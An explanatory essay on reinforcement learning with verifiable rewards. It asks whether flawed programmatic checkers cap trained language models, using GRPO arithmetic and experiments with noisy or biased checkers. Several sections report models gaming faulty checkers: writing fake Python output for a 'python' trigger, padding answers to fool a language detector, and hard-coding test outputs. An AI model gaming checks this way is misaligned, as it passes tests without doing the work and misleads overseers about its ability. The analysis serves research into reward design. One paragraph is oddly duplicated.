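# Do programmatic checkers limit trained models to what the checkers' authors thought was correct?

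## What a checker is and how a model learns from one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task. Each attempt receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system's parameters to make attempts with high rewards more likely. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it in particular ways. For several years the reward came mostly from people, who compared pairs of answers. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.

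A newer method takes the reward from an ordinary program, which might compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one, or run the model's code against tests. Such a program, called a programmatic checker or simply a checker, takes a model's output and returns a verdict or a score without a human judging that output. The specifier is the person or system that writes the checker and so decides what it counts as correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open family of language models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLVR has become the dominant way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

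A specifier can only write down what they know to look for. If the model becomes better at the task than the specifier, training against the checker might limit the model to the specifier's idea of a good solution, or the model might surpass it. Which happens depends a good deal on how training uses the checker's verdicts to change the model.

### From attempts to an update

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) using the usual cycle. At each step, the model wrote 16 rollouts, or complete attempts, for each of 32 questions. A rollout could be tens of thousands of word fragments long. The checker scored all 512 rollouts, the training algorithm used the scores to update the model once, and the next step began with new questions. R1-Zero, the first version of the model, trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics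 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The reward can be very simple. In *Tulu 3*, a correct answer earned 10 and anything else earned 0. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were math problems where the model's answer had to match the reference answer exactly. The other half were instructions with a checkable constraint, and the developers wrote one verification function for each type of constraint.

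Most RLVR now uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores a rollout against the other rollouts for the same question. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It also clips large changes and penalises the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. In the original version every word fragment in a rollout carries the same advantage, so a verdict on the last line raises or lowers the whole chain of reasoning that led there.

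The table shows four rollouts, A to D, of which only A and B are correct. It gives each rollout's reward, then its advantage, under a checker that makes no mistakes, one that wrongly rejects B, and one that wrongly accepts C.

| Rollout | Really correct? | Faultless checker | Checker rejects B | Checker accepts C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1, +1.00 | 1, +1.73 | 1, +0.58 |
| B | yes | 1, +1.00 | 0, −0.58 | 1, +0.58 |
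| C | no | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.58 | 1, +0.58 |
| D | no | 0, −1.00 | 0, −0.58 | 0, −1.73 |

With the faultless checker, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right and wrong answers get equal pushes in opposite directions. When the checker rejects B, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43. B then gets −0.58, the same as the two wrong answers, and A gets a stronger push than it would from a faultless checker. If A and B use different methods, the update favours A's method even though both work. In the last column, the checker makes the opposite mistake and accepts the wrong answer C, which gets the same upward push as the two right ones.

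The values +1.73 and −0.58 come from dividing by the population standard deviation, a convention that *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on training robot controllers, states explicitly. Dividing by the sample standard deviation gives +1.5 and −0.5, and variants of GRPO that skip the division give +0.75 and −0.25. Under all three conventions, B gets the same value as the wrong answers, because the algorithm receives only a zero for B.

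The formula also shows when a wrong rejection does the most harm. If a share p of the group passes, each passing rollout has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failing one −√(p/(1−p)). With one pass in 16, the passing rollout gets about +3.87 and the 15 failures get −0.26 each, so a rare success changes the model a lot. If the checker wrongly rejects that success, all 16 rewards are zero, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, so a group with uniform scores adds almost nothing, however many of its rollouts were wrong. When every rollout passes, a state called saturation, the model likewise learns nothing more from the reward, even if some of the passing rollouts are much better than others.

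RLVR can also reinforce only what the model already produces at least occasionally, a limit that does not come from the specifier. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, training made the model's majority answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. That was a small model in 2024, trained against a learned reward model, so the result may not carry over to today's systems. Still, when a trained model fails to go beyond its specifier, the checker may not be the cause.

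### The kinds of checker

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic mathematics, unit tests, proof checking, database look-ups and game results as the domains where a program can do the scoring. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and also covered scripts that grade agents, meaning models that act through tools. Together with open-ended scores, that gives six main kinds:

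- Answer key: the program extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals a stored one, by string rules, a numerical tolerance or algebra.
- Test suite: the program runs the submitted code on inputs that the specifier chose and compares the results with the ones the specifier expects.
- Final-state check: once an agent has finished, a script inspects the files, database or web page that it leaves behind.
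- Proof checker: the kernel of a proof assistant such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the ones before.
- Game rules: the program plays out the moves and reports a win, a loss or a draw.
- Open-ended score: the program measures a quantity, such as length or running time, and more (or less) is always better.

Developers also use language models as judges. Gupta and Joshi count these as verifiers, but the models' errors are learned rather than written down by a specifier, which makes these judges a somewhat different problem.

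The specifier needs to know much more beforehand for some checkers on the list than for others. Writing an answer key requires knowing the right answers, but a person can write down the rules of chess without knowing any good moves. A test suite lies in between, because the specifier needs to know what the program should return for some inputs but may not know how to write the program.

Even an answer key fixes only the final answer and lets the model reach it by any method. DeepSeek's researchers chose this kind of checker partly for that reason. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would narrow what the model explored, so they rewarded only correct final answers and a simple format. A model trained this way can't outdo the key on the training problems, because its answers are judged only by whether they match the key. It can, however, apply the methods it found to problems that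 have no key.

### The accepted set and the ceiling

A checker's accepted set is every output it would pass, whether or not that output is correct. It usually contains many outputs that the specifier never imagined. The important differences are between this set and the set of correct outputs, and they can go in both directions. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms "false negative" for a correct answer that the checker rejects and "false positive" for an incorrect answer that it accepts.

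Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the distinct values in a list. The specifier's solution returns them in order of first appearance, and the tests require that order, though the task doesn't specify one. The tests reject a function that returns the same values sorted, which is a false negative. They accept a function that stores the expected outputs for the tested lists and returns wrong values for any other list, which is a false positive. A correct function that passes gets the same reward whether it is slow or a hundred times faster than the specifier's.

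Whether an output counts as an error depends on what the specifier meant to reward, and Gupta and Joshi point out that what to reward is itself a choice. A right answer reached through faulty steps is a success if the aim is a right final answer, but a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

They also distinguish random errors from systematic ones. A random error affects all correct outputs (or all incorrect ones) with the same probability, regardless of their other features. If ρ⁺ is the false positive rate and ρ⁻ the false negative rate, a correct output receives an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and an incorrect one receives ρ⁺, so the gap between them is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. A checker that randomly rejects three in ten correct answers and accepts no wrong ones shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.7, which weakens the signal but still favors correct answers. (The division by the standard deviation adds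 a further factor.) A systematic error depends on some feature of the output and can change the direction of the signal. If a checker rejects every answer written as a fraction, the model can learn to write decimals instead and loses little. If it rejects every solution that uses some unfamiliar method, the model can learn to stop using that method.

Training pushes a model towards the output that its checker scores highest. If better outputs exist, the true quality of that top-scoring output is the checker's ceiling. With a pass/fail checker, all accepted outputs tie for the top score, so training favours neither an excellent solution nor an adequate one, and where the model settles depends on what it tended to write before. A checker that gives the better output a lower score is worse, because it trains the model away from that output.

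*DeepSeek-R1* describes an unusually clear case of a specifier's preference lowering a model's performance. The model tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. They found in comparison runs that this reward made the model slightly worse, but they used it anyway because people could read the result.

An imperfect checker does not necessarily limit how good a model's outputs can get. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a simulation that picks the best of N candidates by a score with a given correlation to true quality. With a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, selection achieved 50.2% of the gain that a faultless score would have brought, which matches the theory. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of N candidates keeps improving slowly as N grows, so half of the gain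 also keeps growing, and the imperfect score slows improvement without stopping it. A hard limit appears when the score stops tracking quality among the best outputs, or when the model learns to produce outputs that the score gets wrong. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* holds that only proof kernels, program execution and game rules are sound, take little compute, and are robust against a model trained to exploit them. Program execution arguably needs a qualification, because running a program shows only what it does on the inputs someone chose.

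### Whether a checker is a form of prejudgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that rewards based on human prejudgement usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on what an agent can learn. By prejudgement they mean that an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences, so the agent can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton propose using grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment itself, such as a patient's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured strength of a material.

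A human can give either kind of reward. An expert who rates a cake recipe on paper is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty gives a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton cite two systems as evidence that grounded learning goes further. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go.

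The AI researcher Jason Wei is similarly hopeful. In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he observes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. In his sense, a task is more verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches the solution's quality, and the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

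The opposing worry starts from Wei's own observation that a task can be made easier to verify by "front-loading" some of the work, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases. That work is somebody's judgement about what counts as correct, settled before the model has produced anything. By Silver and Sutton's definition, that looks a lot like prejudgement. It may even be a more extreme form, because a human rater at least sees the output and can be persuaded by it, while someone writing a test suite has to guess in advance what a good output might look like.

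I find it hard to place test suites wholly on either side. When a checker runs a program, the value it returns or the crash it produces doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the specifier decides what to test and what value to expect.

Test suites are only partly grounded. What a program does when it runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the specifier chooses what to test and what values to expect. An answer key has no grounded part. Silver and Sutton warn that an agent trained to match expert answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. They imagine one trained on the answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits. Yet they also quote DeepSeek's work as a success for learning from experience, and DeepSeek rewarded its model in mathematics for matching stored answers. The two passages are compatible if the keys are right, as keys to competition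 problems mostly are. Matching a key becomes a problem when the experts are wrong, or when a question has good answers that the key leaves out.

Wei's law has a similar gap. Its conditions include agreement on what a good solution is and a verdict that tracks quality closely, so they require a checker that is nearly right. If the checker is consistently wrong in some way, the same reasoning implies that training will produce a model that is very good at satisfying the flawed checker. Wei's best example avoids this problem because the checker can measure a solution without anyone knowing the best one. In that example, AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes and scores candidate solutions, looked for the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons.

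Some general accounts of RLVR leave this out. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, credits the method with eliminating the subjectivity of human feedback. It is more accurate to say that the subjectivity moves to an earlier stage, when somebody writes the checker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls incorrect work that passes the check "the only failure mode", which omits false negatives, where the check rejects correct work.

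Grounded rewards don't remove that stage either. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post from August 2026, objects that Silver and Sutton never explain which observations should become rewards or which signal should take priority when two conflict. If exam results are the reward for a tutoring system, whoever writes the exam decides what counts as correct. Silver and Sutton do partly answer this by suggesting that the reward function could keep adapting to user feedback as the agent learns. A checker that stays fixed throughout training isn't corrected in this way. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises Sutton's more recent position as being that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so approximations need continuous updating. That seems to apply to test suites too.

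It is also unclear how much the essay was meant to cover. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of its forecast about future systems but strongly disputes that anyone yet knows how to make such systems care about human welfare. In a comment on the same essay, Byrnes adds that he and its authors have in mind future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far more central part than in reasoning models like OpenAI's o3. Their claim about ceilings therefore rests mostly on games, formal proof and argument. Researchers have begun to test how a language model behaves when a test suite rejects its correct work.

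## What training does when correct work is rejected

Suppose a model can tackle a kind of problem in two ways. The method the specifier had in mind when writing the checker gives a correct result 60% of the time, and the checker accepts all of those correct results. A second method, which didn't occur to the specifier, gives a correct result 90% of the time, but the checker rejects a fraction f of those correct results, perhaps because they are in a form the tests don't allow for. Assume for now that the checker never accepts a wrong result.

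The anticipated method earns an average reward of 0.6. The unanticipated one earns 0.9(1 − f), so training favours it only if

$$0.9(1-f) > 0.6, \quad\text{that is,}\quad f < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

If the checker rejects a quarter of the better method's correct results, that method earns an average reward of 0.675, which is still more than the other method earns. If the checker rejects 40% of them, the better method earns 0.54, and training moves the model to the method that works 60% of the time. The model then succeeds at most 60% of the time, when it could have reached 90%.

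### How much wrongful rejection it takes

If the familiar method succeeds at rate a and the new method at a higher rate b, training abandons the new method once f, the share of its correct results that the checker rejects, exceeds 1 − a/b. The smaller the new method's lead, the fewer rejections this takes. If the familiar method were right 60% of the time and the new one 66%, rejecting just over one in eleven of the new method's correct results would be enough. If the rates were 10% and 90%, the model would still adopt the new method if the checker rejected almost eight in nine of its correct results.

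The same inequality limits how much accuracy the model can lose. If training abandons the better method, then b(1 − f) < a, so b − a < fb, and the model gives up less than f in success rate. A checker that rejects 5% of a new method's correct results can lower accuracy on that kind of problem by at most five percentage points, as long as it accepts no wrong results. The limit depends on the rejection rate for the unfamiliar method's correct results, which may be far higher than the checker's overall rate.

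The overall rate can also mislead. Suppose f = 0.4 and the model starts out using both methods equally often. Three quarters of its results are correct, and the checker rejects 24% of those. As training shifts the model to the familiar method, that percentage drops to zero. Someone who audits the checker on the finished model's output will find no false negatives, because the model has stopped producing the correct work that the checker would reject.

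Random error has a different effect. If the false positive rate ρ⁺ and the false negative rate ρ⁻ are the same for both methods, a method with true success rate s earns on average

$$\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,s.$$

This rises with s as long as ρ⁺ + ρ⁻ is below 1, so the better method still earns more reward. If a checker rejects 40% of all correct results at random, the two methods earn average rewards of 0.36 and 0.54, and the model still moves to the better one. That checker makes more mistakes than one that rejects 40% of the correct results from a single method, but it doesn't limit the model to the worse method.

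False positives can add to the problem when they favour the familiar method. Say the checker rejects 20% of the new method's correct results and also accepts 30% of the familiar method's wrong ones. The new method's average reward is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the familiar method's is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72. Together the two errors cancel the new method's lead, which neither would have done alone.

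This derivation assumes that the model uses one method for all problems and that f and the success rates are fixed, but real training is more flexible. If the checker always rejects the new method on 40% of problems and never on the rest, and the model can tell from the problem whether the new method will be rejected, it can use the old method on the 40% and the new method on the rest, and reach 78%. The model might also learn to present the new method's results in a form the checker accepts, which would lower f during training. Most of the experiments bear on that last possibility.

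### Experiments with random error

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO, the training algorithm whose advantage formula the previous section set out, under a checker that makes random mistakes. They treat each question as a choice among a few recurring ways of answering it, some right and some wrong, and follow the probability p that the model answers wrongly. With one right way and one wrong way, p changes over time as

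$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the same factor that multiplies s above (statisticians call it Youden's index). Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. If J is positive, wrong answers die out however noisy the checker is, and the noise only slows the process down. If J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues call the positive case "rate, not fate".

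They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems and eight rollouts per problem. They ran the real tests, flipped the verdicts at chosen rates, and measured how many of 594 held-out problems the trained model solved on the first attempt. They did five runs at each setting. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
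|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The claim about the final outcome is less certain, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still well behind the clean ones. Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would end up. They found that a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs at random still allowed 40% of the improvement that a clean checker gave.

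In the two rows with J = 0.3, rejecting correct programs did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but their theory of the late stage of training implies the opposite, since errors should die out faster when the checker never rejects correct work. The equation does fit the result if one applies it at the model's actual accuracy. With 13% of answers right, J/σ(p) is about 3.0 for the clean checker, 1.55 for the one that only rejects correct work and 0.68 for the one that only accepts wrong work. That predicts about half and about a quarter of the clean speed for the two faulty checkers, and the observed gains were 40% and 23% of the clean gain. The two differ because, when most answers are wrong, a checker that accepts wrong answers has many more opportunities to make mistakes than one that rejects correct answers.

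In the same mathematical model, if several ways of answering are all correct, training concentrates on whichever was most likely at the start, and the others fade away. So even a faultless checker would tend to narrow a trained model to its habitual method when that method always works. A new method could displace a habitual one only if it succeeded more often.

Larger models have produced similar results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the public MBPP set, each with three tests. With some probability, the noise rate, they inverted every test result for a group of 16 rollouts. They then scored the trained model on 90 held-out problems with the real tests, averaging two evaluations late in training. Runs without noise averaged 0.890. At every noise rate they tried from 5% to 20%, the average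 was within 0.01 of that. It was 0.014 below the noise-free average at 25%, 0.020 below at 30% and 0.084 below at 40%. At 50% the runs varied so much that the average (0.355) means little.

They are cautious about this result. The 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points below the clean result to 1.8 above it, and the intervals don't account for the choice of those particular 90 problems. This type of noise is also mild. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one, where p is now the noise rate, and points the same way whenever p is below half. When Plesner and colleagues inverted single rollouts at a 10% rate, which scrambles the order within a group, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups, though from only two runs.

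The biggest limitation is that Plesner and colleagues drew the noise afresh each time a problem came up, so a checker that rejected a good solution in one round would probably accept it in the next. A test suite that rejects a correct solution, by contrast, will reject it every time, and they say that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent blind spots.

In mathematics the losses seem to be larger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues report that Cai and colleagues found a stronger negative effect from random errors, but also that a correction to the algorithm recovered the lost performance. The general idea is to use both error rates to calculate a method's true success rate from its noisy average reward. But this only shifts and rescales the reward, which GRPO's normalisation would cancel, and Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change of learning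 rate. Rescaling can't help in the 60%/90% example either, because it leaves 0.54 below 0.6. To fix that, the developer would have to know how often the checker rejects each method, including methods the developer hasn't thought of.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied checkers whose mistakes depend on what the model writes. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because an exact checker was also available for these, which let them track the model's real accuracy throughout. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with four rollouts per question, and deliberately broke the checker in various ways.

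One broken checker rejected correct answers containing the mark that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, the typesetting language models use for mathematics, and another rejected correct answers without it. Others accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one or contained a particular word. The table gives each model's accuracy per attempt on 500 new questions after training.

| Checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
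|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the formula mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
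| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that false negatives, even systematic ones, only delay learning. When the checker punished the formula mark, the models first stopped using it and then received an accurate signal. Qwen lost almost no performance under any of the checkers that rejected correct work.

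The word "delay" somewhat understates the effect on OLMo, though. It finished about nine points below the clean run when the checker rejected answers without the mark, and more than 13 points below when the checker rejected half of all correct answers at random. Those gaps might close with longer training, as the theory of random error implies, but the runs ended at 500 steps.

In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer that a language-detection program classified as English. At the start, it wrongly rejected almost every correct answer, so the models had very little to learn from. Both still recovered, but later than with the formula mark. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo kept answering in English and added repeated English words that made the detection program misclassify the text.

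These recoveries were possible because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on the language or layout of the calculation. The model could do the same work and present it differently, so f fell to nearly zero and the success rate stayed high. But the checker also led Qwen to answer English questions in Chinese, an unwanted change that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

### Wrongly accepted work

False positives caused much more trouble in the same experiments. With the checker that accepted roughly correct answers, nearly every wrong answer earned full reward by about step 50. That left almost no reward differences within a group for training to use, and the models stopped improving well short of the clean result. With "python" as the magic word, the models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and lost the ability to add.

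The word itself matters less than the behaviour that comes with it. "Certainly" tends to open an ordinary worked solution, so a model that learns to write it still does arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measure this with "conditional advantage", the average advantage that an exact checker would give to outputs containing the trigger. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Rewarding a phrase that was common at the start and usually came with worse answers led to collapse. For example, rewarding "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions endlessly. Common phrases that came with better answers led to a plateau. Rarer phrases that came with worse answers, such as "let me verify", did no harm because the model used them less.

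The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how good the trained model would be. When Egashira and colleagues halved the band of accepted wrong answers, so that the checker accepted errors on only one side of the right value, it made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse models, probably because it pushed them steadily towards overestimating or underestimating. Plesner and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the tests with language models as judges. A small judge accepted more than 90% of the correct code it saw, but the model trained with it peaked at 0.704, against 0.900 with the tests. They caution that each judge assessed a different model's output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

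Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating the broken checker with an exact one. When the broken checker alone had caused only a plateau, using the exact one for one step in ten restored most of the lost performance. When it had caused a collapse, one exact step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse took one in two. Even then, in most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Because the broken checker gave every answer full marks, the models learned only from the exact steps.

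The findings held across three algorithms and three random seeds, and in a larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters. The results were less predictable when Egashira and colleagues combined the checker that rejected English with the one that accepted "Certainly". Qwen again switched to Chinese, where it had no incentive to write "Certainly", so its learning was only delayed, but OLMo collapsed completely. The outcomes differed because the two models had got around the rejection in different ways.

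### False negatives in real answer matching

The broken checkers in those experiments were artificial. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for false negatives in the answer matching that developers use. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based checker. It rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Xu and colleagues counted one of these as correct only if two language models both judged it correct. By that measure, 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. When they checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand, they found one mistake.

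The figure is a share of the rejected responses, though the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses. There were about a million responses in total, so roughly 9% of them were false negatives.

Most of the errors came from how answers were written. The most common cause was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the stored one, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality. In these cases, the checker rejected the specifier's own answer because it was written differently, not because the model had an original mathematical idea.

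Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that a model should learn to avoid such errors, but the models in Xu and colleagues' training runs apparently didn't. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard problems, and throughout training the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts. By the end, around half of the problems had produced at least one false negative. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the models kept trying new answer formats. The checker's mistakes probably also had too little in common for the models to learn to avoid them. Xu and colleagues sorted them into 31 subcategories, and the form the checker accepted varied from one stored answer to the next. A model can learn to drop a single formatting mark more easily than it can learn an arbitrary format for each problem. Selecting problems with low pass rates may also have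 concentrated the errors, since rejecting correct answers lowers a problem's pass rate.

The rejections deprived the models of useful comparisons. Early in training, the checker found no correct rollout for half of the problems, whereas the language models found none for only 35%. For the other 15%, the model had succeeded, but its success didn't contribute to the update. This gap shrank later. To reduce it, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, also called TinyV, to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. They report faster learning and pass rates up to 10% higher on a set of problems that are difficult to check. Their proof concerns how much each update changes the model, so it supports the claim that the rejections slow learning but doesn't establish that they lower final performance.

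They also found that training only on problems with easily checked answers left models weak on problems that were difficult to check. Developers often leave those problems out because the checker's rules can't handle them, so a checker's limits can shape the model through the choice of problems, before the checker has rejected any answers.

### Wrong reference answers

When the answer key is wrong about a question, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts the key's wrong one. In Rad and colleagues' terms, the false negative rate for that question is 100%, so J is zero at best, and it is negative if the model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer. Training then teaches the model the key's mistake. The average J over all the questions can still be positive, which is one reason the average is less informative than it seems.

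Earlier research had suggested that this hardly matters, because a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on right answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. They then went through the whole set using GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, another language model and manual sampling, and removed 16.4% of it. More than half of the removals were for problems with valid answers missing from the key. The earlier researchers had therefore relied on a checker that rejected some correct answers.

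After cleaning the set, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as labels. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0% lower on a standard set of 500 problems, 10.0% lower on AIME problems and 8.5% lower on AMC problems, both from school competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Accuracy fell by 1.5% even when only 10% of the labels were wrong, and it kept falling steadily as that share grew.

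Because the errors were the model's own, they were easy to learn. The model's average reward was 149% higher than with the correct key, its answers became less varied, and its reasoning got shorter. It did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but solved fewer problems when each had several. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well. Training on random integers as answers was even worse, leaving the model well below where it had started.

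Zhu and Kang's other experiment is closer to real practice than training on a key in which everything is wrong. BIRD is a widely used collection of questions about databases, each with a human-written query that answers it. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 of these, corrected them by hand, and found that 372 (62%) contained errors. They then trained five models, with between 32 and 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. On a separate test set whose errors other researchers had corrected, the models trained on the original versions were between 5.7% and 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

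Of these results, that one comes closest to showing a real specifier's mistakes limiting a trained model. The people who wrote the queries misread some questions or data, the checker graded answers against those misreadings, and the models came out worse. But the loss was much smaller than the share of faulty queries, so the models were far from simply copying the annotators. It isn't clear how much of the loss came from rejecting right answers and how much from accepting wrong ones, because a faulty answer key causes both.

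Neither adjusted algorithms nor reward corrections made up for wrong answers in the training data. Zhu and Kang tried five improved versions of GRPO on mathematics data in which half the answers were wrong, and all five ended up 3.1% to 7.3% behind ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One of the five was a reward correction that Cai and colleagues had proposed. Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, which a developer wouldn't normally know. They argue that it fails because it assumes errors are random, when in practice they depend on the question.

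### When the rejected work has no accepted form

The finding that false negatives only cause delay depends on a correct answer having another form that the checker accepts, as it always did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. With real test suites, some correct methods pass only after being adapted. In the earlier example of a function that returns the distinct values in a list, suppose the model's best method sorts the values, but the tests require order of first appearance. The model can keep the method and add a step that restores the order, though this takes extra work and adds chances for error. If the added step brings the 90% method down to 80%, it still beats the 60% method, so the model ends up with the best method that has an accepted form, and the ceiling is 80%.

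If the checker rejects every form of a method, f is 1 and the method's reward is zero. For example, a test might require a program to call a particular internal function that the better design doesn't use. The model then can't recover by changing its presentation, because the checker rejects the method itself. Training will favour any accepted method that ever succeeds, even one that succeeds 5% of the time, and longer training only completes the shift to that method.

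None of the experiments above tests this case directly. Decimal addition offers few different methods, and the random-error studies by design treat all correct solutions alike. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage helps describe the gap. Their false negatives targeted a formatting mark and a language, which had little to do with whether the answer was right. To produce a ceiling of the 60%/90% kind, a checker would need to reject a feature strongly associated with better work. The closest evidence is from their false positives, where rewarding a feature associated with worse work caused collapse. GRPO compares rollouts only with one another, so penalising good ones should have much the same effect as rewarding bad ones. This is an inference from the algorithm, and the size of the effect in a realistic task is unknown.

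An unfamiliar method is also at a disadvantage because it usually starts out rare. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the shift between two ways of answering is slowest when one of them hardly ever occurs. Once training has made a method rare, fixing the checker will not quickly bring the method back, and if the model no longer produces it at all, training has nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore gain more from fixing a checker early than late.

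If the checker instead rejects every rollout for a problem, the model learns nothing from that problem, because the rewards are uniform. Egashira and colleagues make the same point about whole domains, where training can do no more than plateau. Total rejection can be less harmful than partial rejection. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts solve a problem by a method that the checker rejects, and one passes by the familiar method. The update then strongly reinforces the familiar method and pushes the model away from the rejected one. If the checker had rejected all 16, the model would have kept its habits. It might even improve on such a problem by training on others, although Xu and colleagues' result on hard-to-check problems suggests that this transfer is limited.

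Complete rejection is also easy to miss. Some training methods save computation by discarding groups of rollouts that all got the same reward. If the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem, the problem has no influence on training, and in the records it looks like one that was too hard for the model.

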